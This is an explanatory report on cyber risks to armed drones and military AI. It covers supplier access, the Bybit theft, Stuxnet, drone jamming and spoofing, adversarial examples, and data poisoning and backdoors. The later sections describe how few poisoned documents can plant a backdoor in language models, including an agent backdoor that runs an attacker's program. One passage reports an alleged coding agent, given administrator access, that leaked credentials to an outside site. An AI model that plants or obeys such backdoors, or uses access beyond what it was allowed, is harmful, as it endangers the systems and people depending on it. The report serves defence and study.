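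### Administrators whose work nobody can judge

Some people with great power over military systems work for the supplier, and their supervisors may not understand what they do. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* found that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" with security clearances. Many escorts lacked the skills to follow the engineers' work, and some earned barely more than the minimum wage. One escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

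The escorts had the right citizenship and clearances, so the arrangement looked sound as a check on who had permission, but it did not provide informed approval. ProPublica described an opportunity for spies but did not report a known act of sabotage. Its later article *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat* says the investigation changed government policy. A drone maker could make the same mistake by asking an officer with no programming experience to approve each software release.

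A more recent case involved an unsupervised AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a series of actions by itself. On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported that someone working for the contractor Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. The credentials gave it administrator access and let it avoid the security controls of the normal login process.

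The agent reportedly ran for about two months. The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified, internet-connected network. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) adds that the agent appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. A US standards agency had already flagged that site for a flaw that could let attackers slip instructions to a coding agent. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case or that hackers entered a classified system.

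Accenture said that investigators had found the allegations "to be without merit" and that it had met its legal obligations. It did not say who had investigated, or whether it was denying that the agent had ever been connected. The Pentagon would not discuss its networks. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of the login credentials as confirmed, a stronger claim than the other two accounts of the same WIRED report make. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and the story is so far a detailed allegation that Accenture disputes.

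If it is true, the agent did not need to break into anything. The login was valid and belonged to someone entitled to use the network, so the logs would have recorded the agent's work under the contractor's name. Even an honest employee can undermine a login system by lending a credential or leaving it where others can find it. Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (May 2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the cybersecurity agency, had exposed government cloud keys in an online code folder.

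An agent that has to work on a weapons network should have its own account. An administrator could then limit it to one folder of code, with no access to passwords, new servers or outside websites, and could cancel its permissions without locking out a person. A programmer would still have to read the code it wrote. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on the unclassified network and do something malicious after moving to a classified one.

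None of this involved an AI agent in control of a weapon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn says the department's use of Claude is closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting freely, and that it has no connection to "effectors", the equipment that carries out physical actions. The danger in the Accenture case would be to the code and credentials that other systems depend on.

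### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required at least three authorised people to approve any transfer from its main reserve. On 21 February 2025 they approved a transfer that lost Bybit about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor.

The hackers first attacked a supplier, Safe{Wallet}, a service for accounts that need several signatures. Bybit's staff approved transfers on its website. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the hackers tricked one of Safe's developers earlier that month and took over his computer. They then copied his session tokens for Amazon's cloud. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's finding that the stolen tokens got them past the second login check, and that the developer was one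 of very few staff with such extensive access.

They used that access to alter a program on Safe's website. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the altered program behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit employee prepared a routine transfer, the page saved the transfer's details and sent different ones for signature. After the employee signed, it restored the original details, so the next person also saw the routine transfer.

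The transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the reserve with one of the hackers' own. The hackers then emptied the account in a separate step. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft. Investigators found copies in the signers' browsers.

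Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that everyone had seen the correct destination on the screen and that the web address was genuine. He had an interest in saying so, but the recovered code supports his account. An investigator at the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis gives the same account in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

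Several approvers are a good defence against one dishonest employee or one stolen key. They were no help here because they all relied on the same website. Suppose each approver has a 20 per cent chance, q, of noticing a wrong destination on the screen. If n people check independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

or about 49 per cent for three people. But Bybit's screens showed the right destination, so q was zero, and a hundred approvers looking at that page would have done no better than one.

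The signers could also check a request on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys and shows a request on its own screen before signing it. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such a device could have displayed. One field would have had a different value from a normal transfer, but the rest was a long string of characters that people cannot read. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January, so even a careful signer might have approved the request.

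They suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler account program, limited to ordinary transfers, whose requests a device could display in plain language. A separate service could also have checked each transaction against fixed rules and rejected this one. Safe could have caught the hackers' trick by having a server compare the restored details with the first signature, which they no longer matched. Safe has since added such a comparison. This helps, but hackers who control the page could leave the altered details in place and change how they look on the screen.

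### Target A on the screen, target B in the message

The same substitution could happen at the drone's control station. Suppose an attacker has altered the station's software through a supplier. The drone reports a tank, A, and an ambulance, B. The operator looks at a picture of A and presses "confirm", but the station writes an order to attack B, signs it with her credentials and sends it. The drone finds that the signature is valid and that she may order attacks in this sector, so it attacks B.

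| Check | Would it catch the change from A to B? |
|---|---|
| The drone verifies the signature | No, because her genuine key signed the order for B |
| She enters another login code | No, because nobody is impersonating her |
| A second officer approves on the same software | No, because that officer also sees A |
| A rule limits attacks to a set area | Only if B is outside the area |
| The drone sends the target back for confirmation | Only if the reply appears on a device that the attacker does not control |
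| A separate device shows the order and then signs it | Yes, if she can recognise from it that the target is B |

The condition in the last row matters because she needs a picture that the station cannot change. If the separate device displayed only coordinates, the altered station could show her the picture of A above the coordinates of B. The numbers on the two screens would match, and she would approve the wrong attack even after checking carefully.

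The drone could give each object a number, i, take a picture of it, Pᵢ, and sign the pair (i, Pᵢ) with a key that never leaves the aircraft. The separate device holds the operator's signing key. When the station asks it to sign an order against object i, the device verifies the drone's signature, displays Pᵢ, and signs only if the operator presses a button on the device itself. If the station changes the order from A, the tank, to B, the ambulance, the device shows her the ambulance. The station cannot attach the tank's picture to B's number, because it does not have the drone's key.

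This protects the path between the drone and the operator, but not either end. If the drone's camera or software has already attached the wrong picture to a target, the device will display that picture. If the attacker has also altered the device, perhaps through the same supplier, the operator is no better off than before. The device should therefore come from a different company, and it should have few other functions so that engineers have a realistic chance of verifying its code.

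People are the other weak point. Rivas and colleagues advise designers to assume that users will sometimes sign without reading. An operator who has approved 50 correct orders will probably check the next one less closely, especially with only seconds to decide. Commanders could measure this in training by occasionally sending a mismatched order and counting how often the operator rejects it. A fixed rule that blocks attacks near hospitals would not become less reliable with repetition, but it could not distinguish between two lorries on the same road.

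Unlike Bybit's signers, the drone's operator can watch the video and may see the aircraft turning towards the wrong vehicle in time to stop it. But the altered station also displays the video and could keep showing her the tank, much as Stuxnet showed false readings to staff at an Iranian nuclear plant while it damaged their machines. To guard against this, she would need to receive the drone's signed pictures on the separate device until the attack was over, and every connection that carried them would give an attacker another way to reach that device.

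## Isolated networks and radio links

Every connection to a weapon gives an attacker another possible way in, so an obvious defence is to have fewer connections. An air gap is the absence of any connection between a protected system and outside networks. Staff could prepare the armed drone's routes and target lists on air-gapped computers, but the drone itself cannot be air-gapped as long as its operator controls it by radio.

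### What crosses an air gap

People on an isolated network still need data from outside, and they carry it in by hand. Staff bring satellite images on a removable drive, the manufacturer sends updates on a disc, and a technician connects a maintenance laptop that was on a supplier's network the day before. An employee who has been bribed or deceived over the phone can type in false coordinates. Sensors, such as a drone's camera, also bring in outside data.

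A small risk per drive can become a large risk over a year. Suppose staff bring in 20 drives a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying malicious code, independently of the others. The chance that at least one infected drive arrives within a year is 1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰, or about 52 per cent.

An air gap still makes an attacker's work much harder. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, Olejnik accepts that attackers can cross one, but thinks they would struggle to keep access reliable enough to prepare and carry out an attack. An intruder who relies on other people to carry drives across the gap cannot easily explore the network, correct a mistake or find out whether the attack worked.

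### Agent.btz on the Pentagon's secret networks

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a program inside the Pentagon's classified network that was trying to send signals to its maker. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the program, Agent.btz, had infected the networks for both secret and top-secret material. It spread by copying itself onto thumb drives and from them onto other computers. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn later admitted, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to *Lynn* (Garamone, 2010), a Pentagon news report.

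Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives but never found the one that started the infection. Nakashima's sources thought an American in Afghanistan had probably used a drive in an internet café and then in a classified computer.

It is less clear whether anyone had aimed the program at the Pentagon. Lynn (2010), in *Defending a New Domain*, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Some who cleaned up the infection were not convinced. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, noted that Agent.btz was a variant of an old worm that the security firm Symantec had put in its lowest risk category. Lynn agreed that it was not a very capable threat but stood by his claim.

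Later evidence points to Russia, but not to one particular group. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project on cyber incidents, attributes the infection to Turla, a group with links to the FSB. Quartz's *Russian intelligence group aliases sound like bad wifi network names* found Agent.btz in a 2016 US government list and interpreted the names there as aliases for two other Russian groups. Some former officials told Nakashima that criminals might have written the program, or that someone else had adapted Russian code. The program therefore probably originated in Russia, but it is somewhat less likely that it was a deliberate attack on the Pentagon.

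Officials found no evidence that Agent.btz had reached its controllers or sent them any secrets. Isolation may well have stopped documents from leaving the network, although it did not keep the program out. Blocking outgoing data gives some protection against spies, who have to get data out, but not against saboteurs, who only have to get code in.

The cleanup also did considerable harm. It took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman, and the general in charge of US Strategic Command could not find out within a month how many computers the military had. The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010, even though officers in the field relied on them to download combat imagery. A drone unit under a similar ban might be unable to update its targets, even if its aircraft still worked.

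### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was built to sabotage the Natanz plant in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enriched uranium, so its makers had to get code into the plant but did not need to get data out. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that its purpose was to reprogram industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and to hide the changes from the staff.

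Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers put Stuxnet on the computers of contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's. The contractors then carried it past the guards on their laptops and USB sticks. They also took it to their other customers, and it eventually reached about 100,000 computers around the world. The drone's maintenance contractors would be just as useful to an attacker, because they connect their laptops to one aircraft after another.

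Stuxnet had two main versions. The earlier one, submitted to a virus-checking site by 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later one, found in 2010, changed the centrifuges' speed. It sped them up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again.

Langner found that Stuxnet showed the operators false readings only during the pressure attack, although many accounts say it did so during the speed attack. In the pressure attack, the program recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop to the control room and the automatic alarms. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes the same method. During the speed attack, the later version instead suspended the plant's own control program, so any screen that took its data from the controller would have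 kept showing the last speed stored before the attack.

Replayed data is hard to detect because it was once true. The drone in the previous section signs each picture it sends, but an attacker could record a signed picture of a tank and send it again an hour later, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the drone should sign each picture together with a fresh random number from the operator's device. This stops attackers from replaying pictures over the radio, but an attacker inside the controller, as Stuxnet was, could still feed the drone old images before it signed them.

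In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported, from interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Neither government has formally confirmed this, but few specialists doubt it. The damage is much less certain. Langner estimates that the attack set Iran's programme back by two years, but notes that nobody has published the number of infected controllers and that Iran's centrifuges often broke down even without the attack.

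The attackers could not have called Stuxnet off. It had no function for removing itself from an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran blocked the servers the attackers had used to monitor and modify it, so it then ran without their control.

### Four ways to attack a drone

An attacker can exploit a radio link in ways that do not involve breaking into a computer. News reports about "hacked drones" often fail to distinguish between these methods, although each calls for a different defence.

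| Method | What the attacker does | What the owner loses | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Runs commands or code on the drone, the control station or a supplier's computer | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Fewer flaws and tighter limits on each account |
| Jamming | Drowns out a signal with noise | Availability | A stronger signal, a change of frequency or a cable |
| Spoofing | Sends a forged signal that the receiver accepts | Integrity | Signed signals and comparison with other sensors |
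| Interception | Listens to a signal | Confidentiality | Encryption |

Encrypted video is useless to an eavesdropper without the key, and a signed order is very hard to forge. Neither encryption nor signing helps against a jammer, who does not need to understand the signal, or against an intruder in the control station, who can watch the video after decryption.

*Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported that Iraqi militants with Iranian backing had intercepted and recorded live video from the Predator, an American drone, using a $26 program called SkyGrabber. This was possible because part of the drone's communications link was unprotected. US troops had found Predator video on a militant's laptop in December 2008. A developer of SkyGrabber said in *Drone TV* (2009) that he had designed it to pick up music, photos and films that other people were downloading.

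HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* reports that the militants could see which buildings and roads the Americans were watching, but that a senior defence official said there was no evidence they had jammed the signals or taken control of an aircraft. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009) objected to the word "hack" for this reason. The interception is well established, since American officials admitted an embarrassing failure, but the link to Iran is an American claim. Officials had known of the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s but assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it.

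### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone. An anonymous Iranian engineer described the capture in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. According to The Diplomat's *Did Iran Hack U.S. Drone* (2011), he said that jamming the communications link with noise forced the aircraft onto autopilot, and he called satellite navigation its "weakest point". The Iranians then supposedly spoofed the GPS signals until the drone's navigation system placed it at its home base and it landed.

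The idea is simple. Let p be the aircraft's true position, h its home base and e the error that the forged signal adds. The autopilot sees p + e and flies until this equals h, so the aircraft actually lands at

p = h − e

If the forged signal places the drone 200 km east of its true position, it lands 200 km west of its base, without anyone altering its software. However, Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack ridiculous official says* described the claimed attack as reprogramming the drone's GPS, which would be an intrusion.

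Doing this to a military aircraft is much harder than the equation suggests. Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that an opponent cannot easily forge. The Iranians might have jammed those signals and hoped the drone would fall back on the civilian ones. Aircraft also carry inertial sensors, which estimate position from the aircraft's own movements. A drone that compared this estimate with its GPS position would detect a sudden jump of 200 km, though perhaps not a slow drift. Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* counted at least three major technical hurdles.

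A senior American official called the claim "ludicrous", and others blamed a malfunction, though they could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft intact. Both governments had reasons to mislead. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas used forged civilian GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. Their test proved that the method can work, but not that Iran used it. The only firm fact is that Iran obtained the drone, and anyone who cites the RQ-170 as proof that opponents can hijack military drones is relying on one anonymous engineer.

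### Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, thousands of Ukrainian customers of the satellite company Viasat lost their internet connection. The main cause was a network intrusion, though the outage may have looked like jamming to customers.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* explains that the attackers exploited an incorrect setting in a VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff enter a network from outside. They reached the part of the network used to manage the modems. From there, they sent legitimate commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe dropped off the network, many within about 45 minutes. At the same time, other modems in Ukraine flooded the network with traffic. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had interfered with the satellite. A factory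 reset could repair the modems, but the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because replacing a modem was often quicker.

How the attackers got in is well established. Aerospace America compared Viasat's account with a Johns Hopkins University study and an independent examination of a modem, and all three agreed. The security firm SentinelOne found AcidRain, a program that erases modems. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* says Viasat confirmed that AcidRain was consistent with the attack. AcidRain fits Viasat's own account if the attackers used the management commands to deliver it.

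Viasat does not name the attackers, but Britain, the European Union and the United States all blamed Russia. The technical evidence is weaker. Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* reports that SentinelOne had only medium confidence in the similarities between AcidRain and earlier malware that the FBI had attributed to Russia. The timing of the attack makes the governments' conclusion more convincing.

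About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany also lost their remote-monitoring link. They kept producing electricity because they did not need minute-to-minute instructions. A remotely piloted drone that lost its link in the same way would be useless until someone replaced or reset its modem, even if nobody had jammed the radio or damaged the aircraft.

### Starlink on Russian drones

In the Ukraine war, Russian forces fitted some attack drones with Starlink terminals obtained despite sanctions. The satellite link let operators steer a drone by live video far behind the front and was much harder to jam than an ordinary radio link. Russian forces later lost this link without any jamming or intrusion, in the war's best-documented case of a lost drone link.

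In late January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his ministry was working with SpaceX to stop this. On 1 February Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX's measures appeared to have worked. Within days SpaceX was restricting service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list. Russian military bloggers complained that units had lost their communications, and some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals lost service too.

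The supplier, the Ukrainian government and Russian users all described the cut-off, so there is little doubt that it happened or who did it. Its effect on the fighting is harder to judge because there is no independent count of the drones that Russia could no longer fly. SpaceX did not have to defeat any encryption because the Russians were using its network. A drone that can resist enemy jamming may still lose its link if the foreign company that runs the network changes who may use it.

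### Autonomy and recall

Designers can make a drone less vulnerable by removing its radio link. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, but it limits the drone's range and can break. A drone with a trained model on board can find its target on its own. After its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, Ukraine's security service said some of its drones had lost their signal and continued along planned routes with the help of AI. No independent evidence shows how much those drones did without a pilot.

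If a drone has no radio link, an enemy cannot jam or forge its orders or intercept its video in flight, but the owner cannot recall it either. Suppose 50 drones take off on a one-hour flight, and 20 minutes later headquarters learns that an intruder has altered the target list. An officer could order them back if they had a working link. Otherwise all 50 would attack the wrong targets, and headquarters could do no more about it than Stuxnet's makers could about their worm after August 2010. The intruder would need access only before take-off, perhaps through an update service like the one for Russia's "1001" drone firmware.

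No radio design can guarantee recall and also keep every mission going under jamming. If a jammer blocks all signals, the drone receives nothing whether or not headquarters has sent a recall order, so it has to behave the same way in both cases. If it carries on, it will miss some recall orders, but if it turns back, anyone with a strong enough jammer can cancel a legitimate mission.

Let r be the chance that a flight needs to be recalled, and j the chance that jamming blocks the link when the owner needs it. The table uses r = 2 per cent and j = 40 per cent. It assumes that the two events are independent and that the operator always notices a problem in time.

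| Design | Wrong attacks that nobody can stop | Good missions lost to jamming |
|---|---|---|
| No link | r = 2% | None |
| Attacks unless it receives a recall order | r × j = 0.8% | None |
| Attacks only after final confirmation | None | (1 − r) × j = 39.2% |

If jamming is independent of whether the target is wrong, a recall order prevents more than half of the wrong attacks without losing any missions. The two are not independent in the case that matters most here, because an intruder who had altered the target list would also want to jam the recall order. If the intruder always succeeded, a drone that could be recalled would do no better than one with no link. Requiring confirmation would still prevent those attacks, but an army under heavy jamming would lose about two missions in five and would be tempted to switch the requirement off.

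Attackers could also break in through the radio that receives the recall order, but designers can limit this risk. The drone could accept only a single short message of fixed length, signed and valid for one flight. The code that checks such a message would be small enough to verify. An attacker who stole the signing key could ground the drones but not choose new targets for them.

A drone with no radio link still depends on its sensors. If it navigates by GPS, an opponent can jam or forge the satellite signals without knowing anything about its software. If it compares the ground below with stored pictures instead, snow or bomb damage may cause errors. It also has to recognise the target from its camera images, and an opponent can disguise or repaint a vehicle to mislead the model.

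## Trained models: poisoned data, hidden triggers and misleading inputs

Repainting a vehicle can make a drone's image-recognition model give a wrong answer even if the surrounding software works correctly. An opponent can also tamper with the model's training months before the drone flies. Both attacks are hard to rule out because people gain confidence in ordinary code by specifying what it should do or reading what it does, and both are hard to do with a trained model.

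### What engineers can prove about a model

Proving that a model recognizes tanks correctly would require a specification of what a tank looks like from every angle, in every camouflage pattern and in every kind of weather, and nobody can write one. If engineers could, they would program it directly instead of training a model. Reviewers also cannot read the trained model's weights the way they read code.

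Retraining a model to check its file does not reveal tampering, because training normally starts from random weights and two honest runs on the same images produce different files. A second build server might have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds, but retraining would produce a mismatch every time, whether or not anyone had altered the model. As Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a matching digest therefore does not show whether the documented training procedure produced the file. It shows only that the file has not changed since somebody recorded the digest.

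Engineers can prove something much narrower. For one particular photograph, x, they can sometimes show that the model's answer, f, stays the same under every small change:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε

Suppose a very simple model computes its "tank" score by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 250,000 weights averaging 0.0001 in size, that sum is 25. A tank that scores 0.91 can lose 0.11 before it drops to the drone's threshold of 0.8, so hiding it requires changing pixels by at least 0.11 / 25 = 0.0044. That is just over one step on the 256-level brightness scale most cameras use.

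This guarantee covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but they are all nearly identical to the original. It does not cover a photograph of the same tank from another side, or a picture in which an opponent has covered 1 per cent of the image with a sticker. The sticker changes only 2,500 pixels, but it can change each by up to 1, which could lower the score by 0.25, to 0.66. If the model had mislabelled the original photograph, the proof would guarantee only that it mislabels the near-copies too.

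Real image models have many layers, and a verification tool has to work out how far a change can spread through each one, so the calculation becomes very slow or the limits it produces become too loose to be useful. Broader proofs are possible for small models whose inputs have a clear meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could write rules about them in a way that nobody can for a single pixel.

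### Three ways to mislead a model

Data poisoning means planting altered examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves. A contractor labelling vehicles in training images could mark some tanks as lorries, and the model would learn the mistake. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a mark painted on a roof. Poisoning is the usual way to create a backdoor, but an attacker who can write to the weights file can add one without the training data. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model misreads it, without any change to the model.

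| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A way to add or relabel training examples | A less accurate model, or a backdoor |
| Model backdoor | The training data, the training process or the weights | A chosen error that the attacker can switch on |
| Adversarial example | Control of something the camera sees, or of the image on its way to the model | A wrong answer for that input |

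The best-known adversarial example, which Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, reproduce, is a photograph of a school bus. After researchers added faint noise that people cannot see, a model labelled it an ostrich. An attacker with a copy of the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the model's error and nudge all of them in the harmful direction:

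x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L measures the error and ∇ₓL shows how it changes with each pixel. In the simple model above, an ε of 0.01, less than three levels of brightness, could lower the tank's score by 0.25. This is the same sum as in the proof. Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels and the attacker changes all of them together.

An attacker who lacks the model's weights has to send it many altered images and observe its outputs. This is hardly possible with a drone in flight, but an enemy who has captured and repaired one can do it in a workshop.

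An enemy on the ground has to change the vehicle itself because they cannot edit the pixels in the drone's images. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that changing a physical object can fool a model. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their target model misread it in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. Fooling a drone may be harder, because it views vehicles from changing heights and through dust and haze, and the enemy may not know which version of the model it carries. Smith and Ingram warn that academic attacks on models often ignore such conditions and may fail outside the laboratory.

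### Why 10,000 clean images miss a trigger

Let x be an ordinary image with the correct label y, and let x ⊕ t be the same image with the trigger t added. The attacker picks a false label, y*, and wants a model f that meets two conditions:

Pr[f(x) = y] ≈ the accuracy of a normal model

Pr[f(x ⊕ t) = y*] ≈ 1

The experiment in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows this pattern. The researchers put a three-by-three-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images and gave them all the same false label. They then needed two tests, one on unaltered images for the first condition and one on images with the square for the second.

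A buyer who does not know the trigger can test only the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the drone's model has a backdoor that makes it label any vehicle with a yellow diamond on its roof as an ambulance. The buyer tests it on 10,000 images, none of which contains a yellow diamond, and it gets 9,500 right, as a normal model would. The score would be the same whether the diamond worked every time or never, and testing more images without diamonds would not reveal the backdoor.

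The buyer might get lucky. If one ordinary image in 100,000 happens to contain a yellow diamond, the chance of at least one among 10,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

or about 9.5 per cent. Even then, the tester would see one extra mistake among 500 and would have little reason to look at it closely.

Finding a hidden trigger by trying out possibilities is impractical without some way to narrow the search. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, a three-by-three square can occupy 49,284 positions. If each pixel in the square is either black or white, the square can have 512 patterns, which makes about 25 million combinations of position and pattern. Colours, larger shapes and real objects would add many more.

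Retraining on clean data may even make a backdoor harder to notice. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with language models, adding clean instruction data removed bad behaviour on ordinary prompts but not on prompts with the trigger. A manufacturer that retrained an occasionally misbehaving model on good examples could therefore remove the only visible symptom and leave the backdoor in place.

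A test can also fail because it uses the wrong copy of the model. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram describe research in which compression acts as the trigger, so the model misbehaves only after it is compressed. The drone's buyer should therefore test the compressed model that will run on the drone, not the version on the cloud service.

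### Poisoning with 250 documents

Large language models learn from text that their makers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models much harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

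The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. They trained the other half, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or double that number of tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random places. Each poisoned document began with a passage of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

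The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The researchers measured how much less predictable the output became after the trigger, on a scale where an increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. By the end of training, the increase was over 200 for all sizes. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Under the old assumption of 0.1 per cent, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

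Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a version of Meta's Llama model to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. The largest model they tested was also small compared with the leading commercial ones. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial product. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

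A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent would download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then trained each model in several stages on clean data to make it a working agent.

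The backdoor survived. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which an attacker would not have to plant because the victim's own computer could supply it. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of test prompts for the largest model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it succeeded on only 10.5 per cent for the largest model. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

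These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts, so a model that ran it in 8 per cent of attempts would score about 93 per cent. The measure suits an office agent that meets the same trigger every day, but it would exaggerate the risk for a drone that passes a marked vehicle once.

This study tested a different behaviour with different models and poisoned texts, so it was not a strict replication. It was not independent either, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies. Its main results also used far more poisoned text, with 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1 per cent of 100 billion) compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when only about 500,000 tokens (one in 200,000) were poisoned, but the researchers did not repeat their runs at these lower rates. Together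 the two studies show that a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, but not how many an attacker would need to make a more complex one work reliably.

The results matter most for the commercial language models now on the Pentagon's networks. An attacker could tamper with their training data through public websites, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text taken from Wikipedia. The drone's recognition model learns from a much smaller set of images that the manufacturer collects itself. If that set held 20,000 images, 250 altered ones would make up more than 1 per cent of it, and a careful reviewer could find them by looking at every picture. The person most likely to poison that set is a member of the labelling team.

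### TrojAI's search for backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme for several years to study whether a buyer can find a backdoor in a finished model without seeing its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how government testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams wrote detectors, and the testers ran these on models the teams had never seen.

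The triggers included photo filters over the whole image as well as stickers. In one simulation, a vehicle used laser sensors to find its target, and the trigger was the movement of other objects. When they flanked or followed the vehicle in a certain pattern, it pursued an obstacle instead of the target. An enemy could in principle set off such a backdoor by driving in formation, and nothing in a photograph would look suspicious.

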